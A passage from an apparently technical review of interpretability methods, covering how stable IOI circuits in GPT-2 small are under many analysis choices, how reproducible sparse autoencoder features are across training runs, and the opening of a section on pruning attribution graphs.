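| Extract circuits repeatedly | Overlap is about as low within an order as between orders | Overlap is much higher within an order |
| Run each circuit on the other order | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls towards that of an empty circuit |
| Ablate the edges found only for one order | Both orders suffer alike, or neither does | That order suffers much more |

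The middle row is the most informative because the copying circuits had low overlap and still transferred. But analysts can't assume that circuits are interchangeable, since the analysis of IOI under 15,840 specifications also found functionally uncorrelated ones. The third row accounts for backups only if the analyst also ablates both sets of edges together. If each route can replace the other, removing either one will do little damage, but removing both will do a lot.

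Circuits that transfer well between name orders could still differ in the way Franco and colleagues describe. An edge that carries different signals for the two name orders belongs to both circuits, so a transfer test leaves it intact. Makou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their circuits keep or remove an edge at all token positions at once. To detect such differences, an analyst could swap the signals that reach the name mover head between the two name orders, at a layer where the model has not yet computed the answer. If the head still selects the right name, the signals are interchangeable. If it fails after swaps between orders but not after swaps within one, the same edges carry signals that function differently in each order.

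## One task analysed under 15,840 specifications

Most of the studies described so far changed one or two analysis choices at a time. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method to psychology in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalysed a survey in which the link between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships, with a p-value of 0.012. Preparing the data required five decisions, such as which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile. The reasonable options combined into 120 versions of the data, and the result was statistically significant in only seven. Bell and Kampman (2021) recommended the method to machine-learning researchers in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*. *Modeling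 the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) used it to show that claims about which training algorithm works best depend heavily on the learning rate.

In August 2026, Mahale applied the method to circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The study covers one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, IOI.

### From a circuit to a legal statement

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that describes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". A circuit could supply evidence for either the documentation or the explanations. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts, using the same tool on the same system, would file the same statement. The study is a trial run, because no one is required to file documentation on how GPT-2 small chooses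 between names.

Mahale took every option from published code, which provided seven discovery objectives (the functions a search uses to score edges) and seven ablation methods. Five of the ablation methods use corrupted prompts, which came in four kinds, so there were 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of method and prompt type. With two prompt variants and five random seeds, the grid had 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches. Four metrics and three thresholds for choosing a circuit from each search brought the total to 18,480 specifications. One objective crashed on every run because of an error in the library. Mahale didn't fix the error because the library was part of what the study was testing. Excluding that objective left 15,840 specifications.

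A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement. The main version of the statement names the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale didn't use a language model for this step because the model's own variability would have mixed with that of the circuits. Mahale also pre-registered the study by committing the analysis plan to a public repository before the main run. The plan set the threshold for instability at disagreement in 20% of pairs.

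### Specifications that gave no circuit

The threshold rule chose each circuit's size, from 10 to 10,000 edges, according to how the circuit scored on the metric. For 8,279 specifications, or 52.3%, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 gave a claim, but the losses were very uneven:

| Metric | Gave a claim | Discarded | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 13 | 0.3% |
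| KL divergence | 1,467 | 2,493 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 2,690 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 3,083 | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness usually measures how much removing the selected parts changes the output, and sufficiency measures how well those parts reproduce the output alone. Damaging a behaviour is easier than reproducing it, which probably explains much of the gap. Because of this gap, comprehensiveness supplies 52% of the claims instead of the 25% in the design. Mahale had seen the imbalance in a small trial and disclosed it before finalising the plan, but it still affects every figure that pools the metrics.

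### Flip rate and modal share

Two numbers summarise the claims. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, give different claims:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of specifications, n_c is the number that give claim c, and the sum runs over all the claims. The modal share is the proportion of specifications that give the most common claim.

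Suppose ten specifications produce three different claims, with five specifications giving the first, three the second and two the third. The sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90 = 0.689. The modal share is 5/10 = 0.5. An analyst who reports the most common claim therefore agrees with half the specifications, even though more than two thirds of pairs disagree.

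The flip rate can't reach 1 in a large grid with few possible claims. With nine claims, as in this study, its maximum is about 0.889, which it reaches when all nine are equally common.

### Early layers or late layers

Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2% and a modal share of 41.1%. The nine claims were distributed as follows:

| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 477 | 36 | 3,107 |
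| Middle | 269 | 283 | 90 |
| Late | 2,153 | 657 | 489 |

The most common claim places the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common in late layers. Mahale calls this a contradiction, but much of it comes from circuit size. All the circuits with 5,000 edges led to a single claim, as did all those with 10,000. Judging by the counts, that claim was "early layers, distributed" both times, so these two sizes account for 2,692 of the 3,107 specifications behind the most common claim. A circuit that large probably includes nearly every head and MLP, so the dominance of early layers in it is weak evidence about where the model chooses the name. The sparse circuits mostly have 10 or 20 edges. One ranking of edges could produce both claims if its top few edges were in late layers and the analyst cut it off at different points.

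Differences in size also lower the overlap between circuits, which had a median Jaccard index of only 0.04. Based on the published sizes, about 47% of pairs differ so much in size that their index could not exceed 0.04.

Mahale then tested how far a shared standard would help, by comparing only specifications that agree on one choice:

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate | Reduction, in percentage points |
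|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | – |
| Metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Ablation method | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Corruption | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Seed | 73.1% | 0.1 |

The metric matters most, but 59.4% of pairs still disagree when it is fixed. The seed, which selects the prompts, hardly matters. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a similar contrast for circuits made of whole components. IOI circuits for GPT-2 small from three seeds, with all other settings fixed, had a mean Jaccard index of 0.80. But one of these circuits scored 1.00 on a patching test and 0.70 on an ablation test.

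The table shows the effect of fixing one choice at a time, so it may understate how much a standard that fixes several choices could reduce disagreement. In a separate analysis, the interaction between ablation method and corruption explained 78.8% of the variation in the logarithm of circuit size. If only one of the two is fixed, the other can still change the size, so fixing both could reduce disagreement by more than 5.2 points, the sum of their separate effects.

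Removing the size class from the statement, leaving only the dominant layers, lowered the flip rate to 57.3%. When Mahale also compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the rate fell to 27.1% (95% confidence interval 25.5% to 28.6%), still above the 20% threshold set in advance. Because size can't contribute to these remaining flips, they are the strongest evidence in the study that the choices change where an analyst would locate the behaviour.

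### Comparison with random circuits

To give the flip rate a baseline, Mahale built 1,000 random versions of the grid, replacing each circuit with the same number of random edges. With all circuit sizes pooled, the random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, lower than the 73.2% for the discovered circuits. Taken at face value, this would mean the search methods are less consistent than chance.

The comparison is misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 heads and MLPs, and so always gives the same claim. About 45% of the specifications have circuits that large. Their random counterparts agree perfectly, although they contain no information about the task. With size held fixed, the order reverses, and the flip rate is 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. These figures use the full statement, including the size class. Some of the individual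 sizes are:

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The fixed-size average of 27.5% understates how unstable the small circuits are, because it mainly combines small circuits that often disagree with huge ones that never do. Pairs of 10-edge circuits make up 53% of all same-size pairs, and pairs of 10,000-edge circuits another 36%. Leaving out the two largest sizes raises the average to about 45%. The discovered circuits still carry information, as their advantage at small sizes shows.

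Pooling circuits of different sizes also affected another planned comparison. In the pooled data, circuits differed in which prompts they got right 39.7% of the time, while claims flipped 73.2% of the time, which suggested that analysts' statements vary more than the circuits' behaviour. When size was held fixed, the gap was smaller than the pre-registered minimum of 10 percentage points at six of the ten sizes, and negative at five of those six. Mahale warns that any multiverse analysis can go wrong in this way if its specifications select objects of different sizes.

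### Are the circuits interchangeable?

The copying experiments raise an obvious objection to these results. There, circuits with different edges performed alike, so a high flip rate might only show which of several equivalent circuits a search happened to return. Mahale answers with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two circuits agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

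Kappa is 1 when two circuits have identical patterns of right and wrong answers, and about 0 when the patterns are unrelated. The IOI circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but their kappa was 0.015. Mahale concludes that they are functionally uncorrelated and so can't be interchangeable.

Kappa can't support such a strong conclusion, for different reasons in the smallest and largest circuits. The smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts. That is roughly chance if being right means ranking the correct name above the wrong one, as it usually does for this task. Two circuits performing at chance will have a kappa near zero, but neither explains how the model does the task. Nearly a third of the claims come from circuits with only 10 edges.

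The largest circuits were right on about 95% of prompts, and there kappa depends on a handful of errors. Suppose two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, which gives:

| Errors in common | Prompts on which they agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 90 | −0.05 |
| 1 of 5 | 92 | 0.16 |
| 5 of 5 | 100 | 1.00 |

Two circuits could fall in the first row even if they share the mechanism that produces the 95 right answers and each lacks a few minor edges that the other has. A kappa near zero shows that their errors don't coincide, but it doesn't show that they reach their correct answers in different ways.

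The copying circuits illustrate this. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, but kappa between frequency bands was only 0.15 to 0.27. These same circuits transferred almost perfectly. Kappa within a band was near zero, though that may be an artefact. Each extraction had its own set of prompts, so if the calculation paired answers from different sets, kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits did.

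With size fixed, Mahale's circuits have kappas between 0.016 and 0.047, still lower than those of the copying circuits from different bands. The two studies' designs differ enough to explain some of the gap. Makou and colleagues varied only the vocabulary. Their circuits were accurate in the four larger models, and within a model the average sizes for different bands differed by at most 27%. Mahale varied almost everything, and the resulting circuits differed in size by up to a factor of a thousand and had accuracies from chance level to 95%.

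The two findings can therefore both be true. Similar settings can yield interchangeable circuits that all do the task, while very different settings yield circuits that differ in substance, including many that don't do it. We can't tell from Mahale's study how much instability would remain among only the circuits that do the task. An analyst could find out by keeping only accurate circuits of similar size and testing whether the edges most of them share account for their accuracy, as the shared edges did in the copying task.

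### Which choices belong in the grid

Psychologists have had a similar argument about multiverse analysis. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) object that researchers often treat options as interchangeable when some are plainly better or answer a different question. If an analysis has five decisions with two options each, and one option is better every time, only one of the 32 specifications is fully justified, and the other 31 can obscure its result. They recommend pooling options only when there is a principled reason to consider them equivalent, and treating the analysis as exploratory when the equivalence is uncertain.

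By this standard, pooling Mahale's metrics is questionable, because comprehensiveness measures whether the model needs the circuit, while sufficiency measures whether the circuit is enough. Pooling the ablation methods is questionable for the same reason. Published code shows that somebody used an option, but not that the option suits the question.

The objection has less force for an auditor. No standard specifies which metric or ablation a company must use, so the company could choose any of these options and cite a source for it. The wide grid is therefore realistic for an audit. The 73.2% figure is a fair estimate of how often two unconstrained choices from the grid would lead to different filings, but not of how uncertain researchers should be about the mechanism once they have settled on a question.

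Researchers also disagree about how to read a multiverse. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes an estimate-centred reading, which looks at the spread of results, from a specification-centred one, which traces how each choice affects the results. It reports that scholars tend to favour the second. Here the table of choices held fixed is more useful than the overall flip rate, because it shows that the metric is the first thing to standardise.

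### A rule for filing

Mahale proposes that a company should file a claim based on a circuit only if

modal share ≥ 1 − tolerance

The company would first list the choices a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each option, and publish the program that turns circuits into claims. It would then run the grid and report the modal share, the flip rate and the discards. A regulator would not have to decide which analysis is correct. At tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the modal share would have to reach 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The IOI claim has a modal share of 0.41, so it fails at all three tolerances. The vaguest statement Mahale tested, written for people affected by a decision, also fails all three. It has only two possible wordings, and its modal share is 0.73.

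Requiring companies to disclose their choices is sensible, but the rule has gaps. A company that draws up its own list could leave out options that change the result or add several nearly identical ones. The rule also favours empty claims, since random circuits with 1,000 edges or more always give the same statement and would pass at any tolerance. A company should have to show that its claim is more stable than one from random circuits of the same size, and that its circuits perform the task. A tolerance of 20% also allows a claim with a modal share of 0.80, which in a large grid has a flip rate of at least 32%, well above the 20% that Mahale counts as unstable.

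It is also uncertain whether regulators will want circuits. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's explanation duties mostly concern systems and decisions. For AI agents that take many steps, it expects compliance to depend more on records of inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes. A more basic obstacle, according to Jankov and Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), is that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the technical evidence. A company that uses another firm's model may have no access to the model's activations.

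### One model and one task

These results come from one small model and one task, which is their main limitation. Mahale also notes that the grid includes only the options available in the library, which excludes optimal ablation, and so calls the measured flip rate a lower bound. That doesn't follow, because adding specifications could lower the rate if they agreed with the most common claim.

Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M, a model with a different architecture that can do the same task. The replication uses the same grid with three seeds instead of five, for a total of 924 searches. The plan defines what would count as a failure to replicate. Mahale had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026, and no results seem to have come out by early December.

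## Sparse autoencoder features across training runs

Analysts obtain features by training a second model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the first model's activations. The features can change with the SAE's training data, settings and random seed, so two analysts studying the same model may have different features to choose from before they start looking for a circuit. Analysts who disagree about an IOI circuit are at least choosing from the same attention heads, MLPs and edges, because those parts exist before anyone analyses the model.

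### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Researchers turned to features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. This may happen because a model uses overlapping directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. If only a few of these concepts are present in any one piece of text, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may be able to separate them.

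An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrices W and offsets b are learned, and σ sets negative values to zero. Each number in f is the activation of one feature. Each feature's direction is its column in W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus the offset. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

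Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most features at zero. One way to do this is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total activation:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. The main alternative, TopK, keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

After training a sparse autoencoder, researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the text that activates it. They can then use the feature as a unit in a circuit, or steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the residual stream. But the loss is low for any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well with few active features, and different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries.

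### Matching features between two runs

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so an analyst comparing two dictionaries first has to match their features. Analysts usually measure the cosine similarity between two features' directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The analyst can take each feature's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, or use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A feature counts as shared if its similarity to its match reaches a threshold, often 0.7.

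Suppose two runs each learn four features, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0 |
| A4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The best one-to-one pairing is A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 and A4–B4. A3's nearest neighbour is B2, but A2 has already taken it. The share of A's features that also appear in B is then:

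| Threshold | One-to-one | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 25% |

In real dictionaries, the matching rule seems to matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and matched almost the same features. The threshold matters more. As they raised it, the share of stable features fell for every type of SAE they tested, but the ranking of the types stayed the same.

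A threshold of 0.7 has some experimental support. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added features from a GPT-2 SAE one at a time to a smaller SAE. Features whose similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction, which suggests that they carried new information. More similar features tended to make it worse, because they duplicated what was already there. The threshold is not universal, since the researchers used 0.4 for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

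### Same data, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

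The share of features unique to one run fell only slowly as runs were added. With nine seeds, about 35% of a run's features still appeared in no other run. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest counterpart in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features.

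Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. Matched features in their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.80. That figure is an average, while the 42% is a share of features, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. In the example above, the four pairs average 0.65, but only half reach 0.7. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, compared only decoder directions, and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results.

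The researchers also had a language model compare written descriptions of matched features to check whether similar directions mean similar things. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58, about 83% of the total, averaged 8.3 out of 10, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

The two groups disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, while Song and colleagues found the reverse, partly because many features in their L1 SAEs rarely fired. Results from Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 support Paulo and Belrose. In the table, a stable feature has a match in at least 95% of other runs and an unstable one in at most 5%. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

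| Type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 SAE is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least well, so an analyst who judged only by stability would pick the worst reconstruction. In the last two rows, JumpReLU matches TopK's reconstruction with fewer unstable features, so greater stability doesn't always mean worse reconstruction.

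### What the unstable features do

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token, on one layer of GPT-2. This let them estimate how often each feature in one run reappeared in the other 95. The features fell mostly into two groups, a large one that recurred in nearly every run and a small one that recurred in almost none.

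To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, the researchers switched off a random set of the stable ones and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. They used more unstable features because these fire less often, on average on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. By those averages, the unstable set accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations, but removing it did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions.

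Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar expressions. Such descriptions can't establish that a feature is real, because they can sound plausible even for features from SAEs trained on a random network.

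Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether unstable features are noise or different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one run learns the four axes of a four-dimensional space:

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

and another run learns these directions:

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

Every direction in the first set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the second, so no feature matches at a threshold of 0.7. Each set can still describe any point in the space, so the subspace is stable even though the individual features are not.

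The researchers found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as their own. They also created artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, however, the unstable features occupy a large subspace. By the researchers' measure, its effective dimension is about 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the same number of stable features. A random subspace of 500 dimensions would capture 65% of the squared length of a typical vector, so high overlap is weak evidence by itself. More direct evidence is that the fit between runs tracked the fit within a run as the researchers varied the number of dimensions. They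 don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

### Sparsity and crowding

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the effect of k. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M at each of three values of k, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, they found:

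| k | Stable features | Features active often enough to analyse |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 97.3% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 89.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 21.4% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2, because matching in two runs is an easier test. A feature that reappears in 80% of runs would pass that test 64% of the time but fall well short of the 95% that Gerasimov and colleagues require.

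At k = 256, 69.3% of features never fired. These dead features don't fully explain the collapse, since only about 16% of the features that did fire were stable. Adjusting the similarity threshold didn't explain it either. But an SAE with mostly dead features has trained badly. The setting is also hardly sparse, since 256 active features is half the number of dimensions in this model's activations. The 3.4% figure is better read as a warning about extreme settings than as an estimate for typical SAEs.

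Training many SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. They gave a simple classifier six statistics for each feature, such as how often it fires and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. At k = 64, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was neighbour crowding, which is a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

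Features in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that these regions contain important concepts that every run has to represent. The classifier also worked on GPT-2, with an AUROC of 0.772, but only after they rescaled the statistics for that model. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, which is worse than chance.

All these seed experiments also kept the order of the training data fixed. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes runs easier to match, so SAEs trained independently by two groups may agree less.

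### The same dictionary can give different explanations

Two runs can learn nearly the same directions and still activate different features on the same text. If a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), there are two ways to write the activation (2, 1) with two features:

(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(2, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1)

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations. On Pythia-160M, matched directions in their TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.813, but the sets of active features had an average Jaccard index of only 0.398, which corresponds to about 23 shared features out of the 40 active per token. Two analysts could therefore use similar dictionaries and still explain the same prompt with different features.

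Lim and colleagues found much closer agreement, with a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched features. But they checked only stable features, while Nelson and colleagues included all features. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting feature stability across seeds along with reconstruction error. The overlap between active features is also worth reporting, because it can be low even when the dictionaries look alike.

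### Proposed remedies

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The share of live features that matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, when matches had to pass the strict test on both encoder and decoder.

Much of this gain came from shrinking the dictionary. At k = 40, the penalty cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. This implies that the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, so it less than doubled if it started near 330. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might do as well. They have not yet made that comparison.

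Their SAEs were also unusually unstable without the penalty. Fewer than 10% of decoder directions had a match, while Lim and colleagues found 64% stable at the same layer of the same model. Differences in training may explain part of this gap. Among the features Lim and colleagues could classify, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. The penalty might therefore help less in an SAE that is already well trained.

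Steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But the researchers tested only features for which they could generate a valid description, which excluded 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE. If those had all counted as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate would have been 8.0%.

Other remedies keep more of the dictionary. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) require the inner product of each feature's encoder weights and decoder direction to equal 1. This constraint nearly eliminated dead features and made runs more similar. They also caution that the stability reported for an earlier method, archetypal SAEs, came from starting every run at the same point. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from one seed. Agreement between such dictionaries is weak evidence that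 independent runs would agree.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. The method requires several training runs to produce one dictionary. Some features also became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions help the reconstruction.

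### Real units, useful units or parts of a subspace

Researchers draw different conclusions from these results. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the view that SAEs can find a model's real units. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a fixed set, and prove that a well-trained SAE with m features will recover atom i whenever

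p_i ≥ C × (combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common)

where p_i is how often the atom occurs and C is a constant. On this view, instability mostly affects rare atoms, and larger dictionaries should keep the common features of smaller ones while adding rarer ones.

They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different data shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't look for sparse descriptions. This is good evidence for a common core, but 70% of 4,096 features is only about 2% of the features in the largest SAE, so the result leaves open whether most of that SAE's features are real in the same sense.

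Paulo and Belrose, as well as Leask and colleagues, treat an SAE as one useful decomposition among several. If they are right, the features should depend on the settings, and a good dictionary for one task may be a poor one for another. Leask and colleagues give the example of shapes that come in three colours and three forms. With six features, one for each colour and shape, representing a blue square takes two active features. With nine features, one for each combination, it takes only one, so a sparsity penalty favours the nine even though "blue" and "square" are simpler concepts. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE and found that an "Einstein" feature broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

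Peng and colleagues reply that such compounds come from a dictionary that is too small or too sparse, and that the parts separate again when the dictionary is large enough and enough features can be active. In their SAEs, a feature for words beginning with "a" was present at size 512, was replaced by features for "ab", "ap" and "as" at intermediate sizes, and returned at 131,072. It no longer disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest. But in the seed experiments, raising k, the number of active features, made TopK features less reproducible, so a setting that avoids compounds may also make features differ more between runs. Dictionary size had mixed effects on stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the unstable share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at one layer of GPT-2 and rose from 6.2% to 46.8%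 at one layer of Pythia-160M.

Half the features in GPT-2 recur in at least 95% of runs, which is hard to explain if features are only a useful decomposition. But about 8% of features remained unstable even after 10 billion training tokens, and the view that features are real units doesn't easily explain these. Gerasimov and colleagues account for the unstable features by treating the subspace as the reproducible unit. On their account, individual directions should vary across runs while the space they span stays the same.

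Lim and colleagues argue against one version of this account, that a crowded feature matches only because some direction in a shared subspace happens to be close. The best match fired on the same tokens as the original feature, but the second-best match did not. They tested only stable features, so the result supports treating those as individual units but is not evidence about unstable ones. A more direct test would be to replace all the unstable features of one SAE with those of another run, refit only the activations, and measure the reconstruction. If the subspace is what matters, the replacements should reconstruct almost as well as the original group and much better than the same number of random directions.

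## Attribution graphs under different pruning thresholds

Researchers also build circuits from learned features, hoping to read each step of a computation as a concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does this for one prompt at a time. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly features and whose edges show how strongly one node affects another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph before reading it. They set the pruning thresholds by hand and call the choice "arbitrary".

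### Replacing MLPs with features

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model, but not how the model computes them. A transcoder uses similar features to imitate a computation, receiving an MLP's input and predicting its output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

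a_l = σ(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_{1→l} a_1 + D_{2→l} a_2 + … + D_{l→l} a_l

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_l is the predicted MLP output. Training determines the matrices E and D, and σ sets weak activations to zero. If several successive MLPs reinforce the same concept, a single feature can represent it.

Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10 million and 30 million features respectively. When they replaced the small model's MLPs with its largest transcoder, the altered model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so for each prompt they build a closer copy:

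1. They run the original model and store its attention patterns and normalisation factors.
2. They freeze these values in the copy, which uses the transcoder in place of the MLPs.
3. At each layer and token, they add back the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to predict. This correction becomes an error node in the graph.

The copy now gives exactly the original output for that prompt. Freezing attention and normalisation also makes the direct effects between features linear:

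edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The edge weight covers every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature. A feature's input is therefore the sum of its incoming edge weights. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for them.

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph for this prompt has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

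### Pruning by influence

To rank the nodes, the method ignores the signs of the edges and rescales each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the answer. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the totals for every pair of nodes are

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

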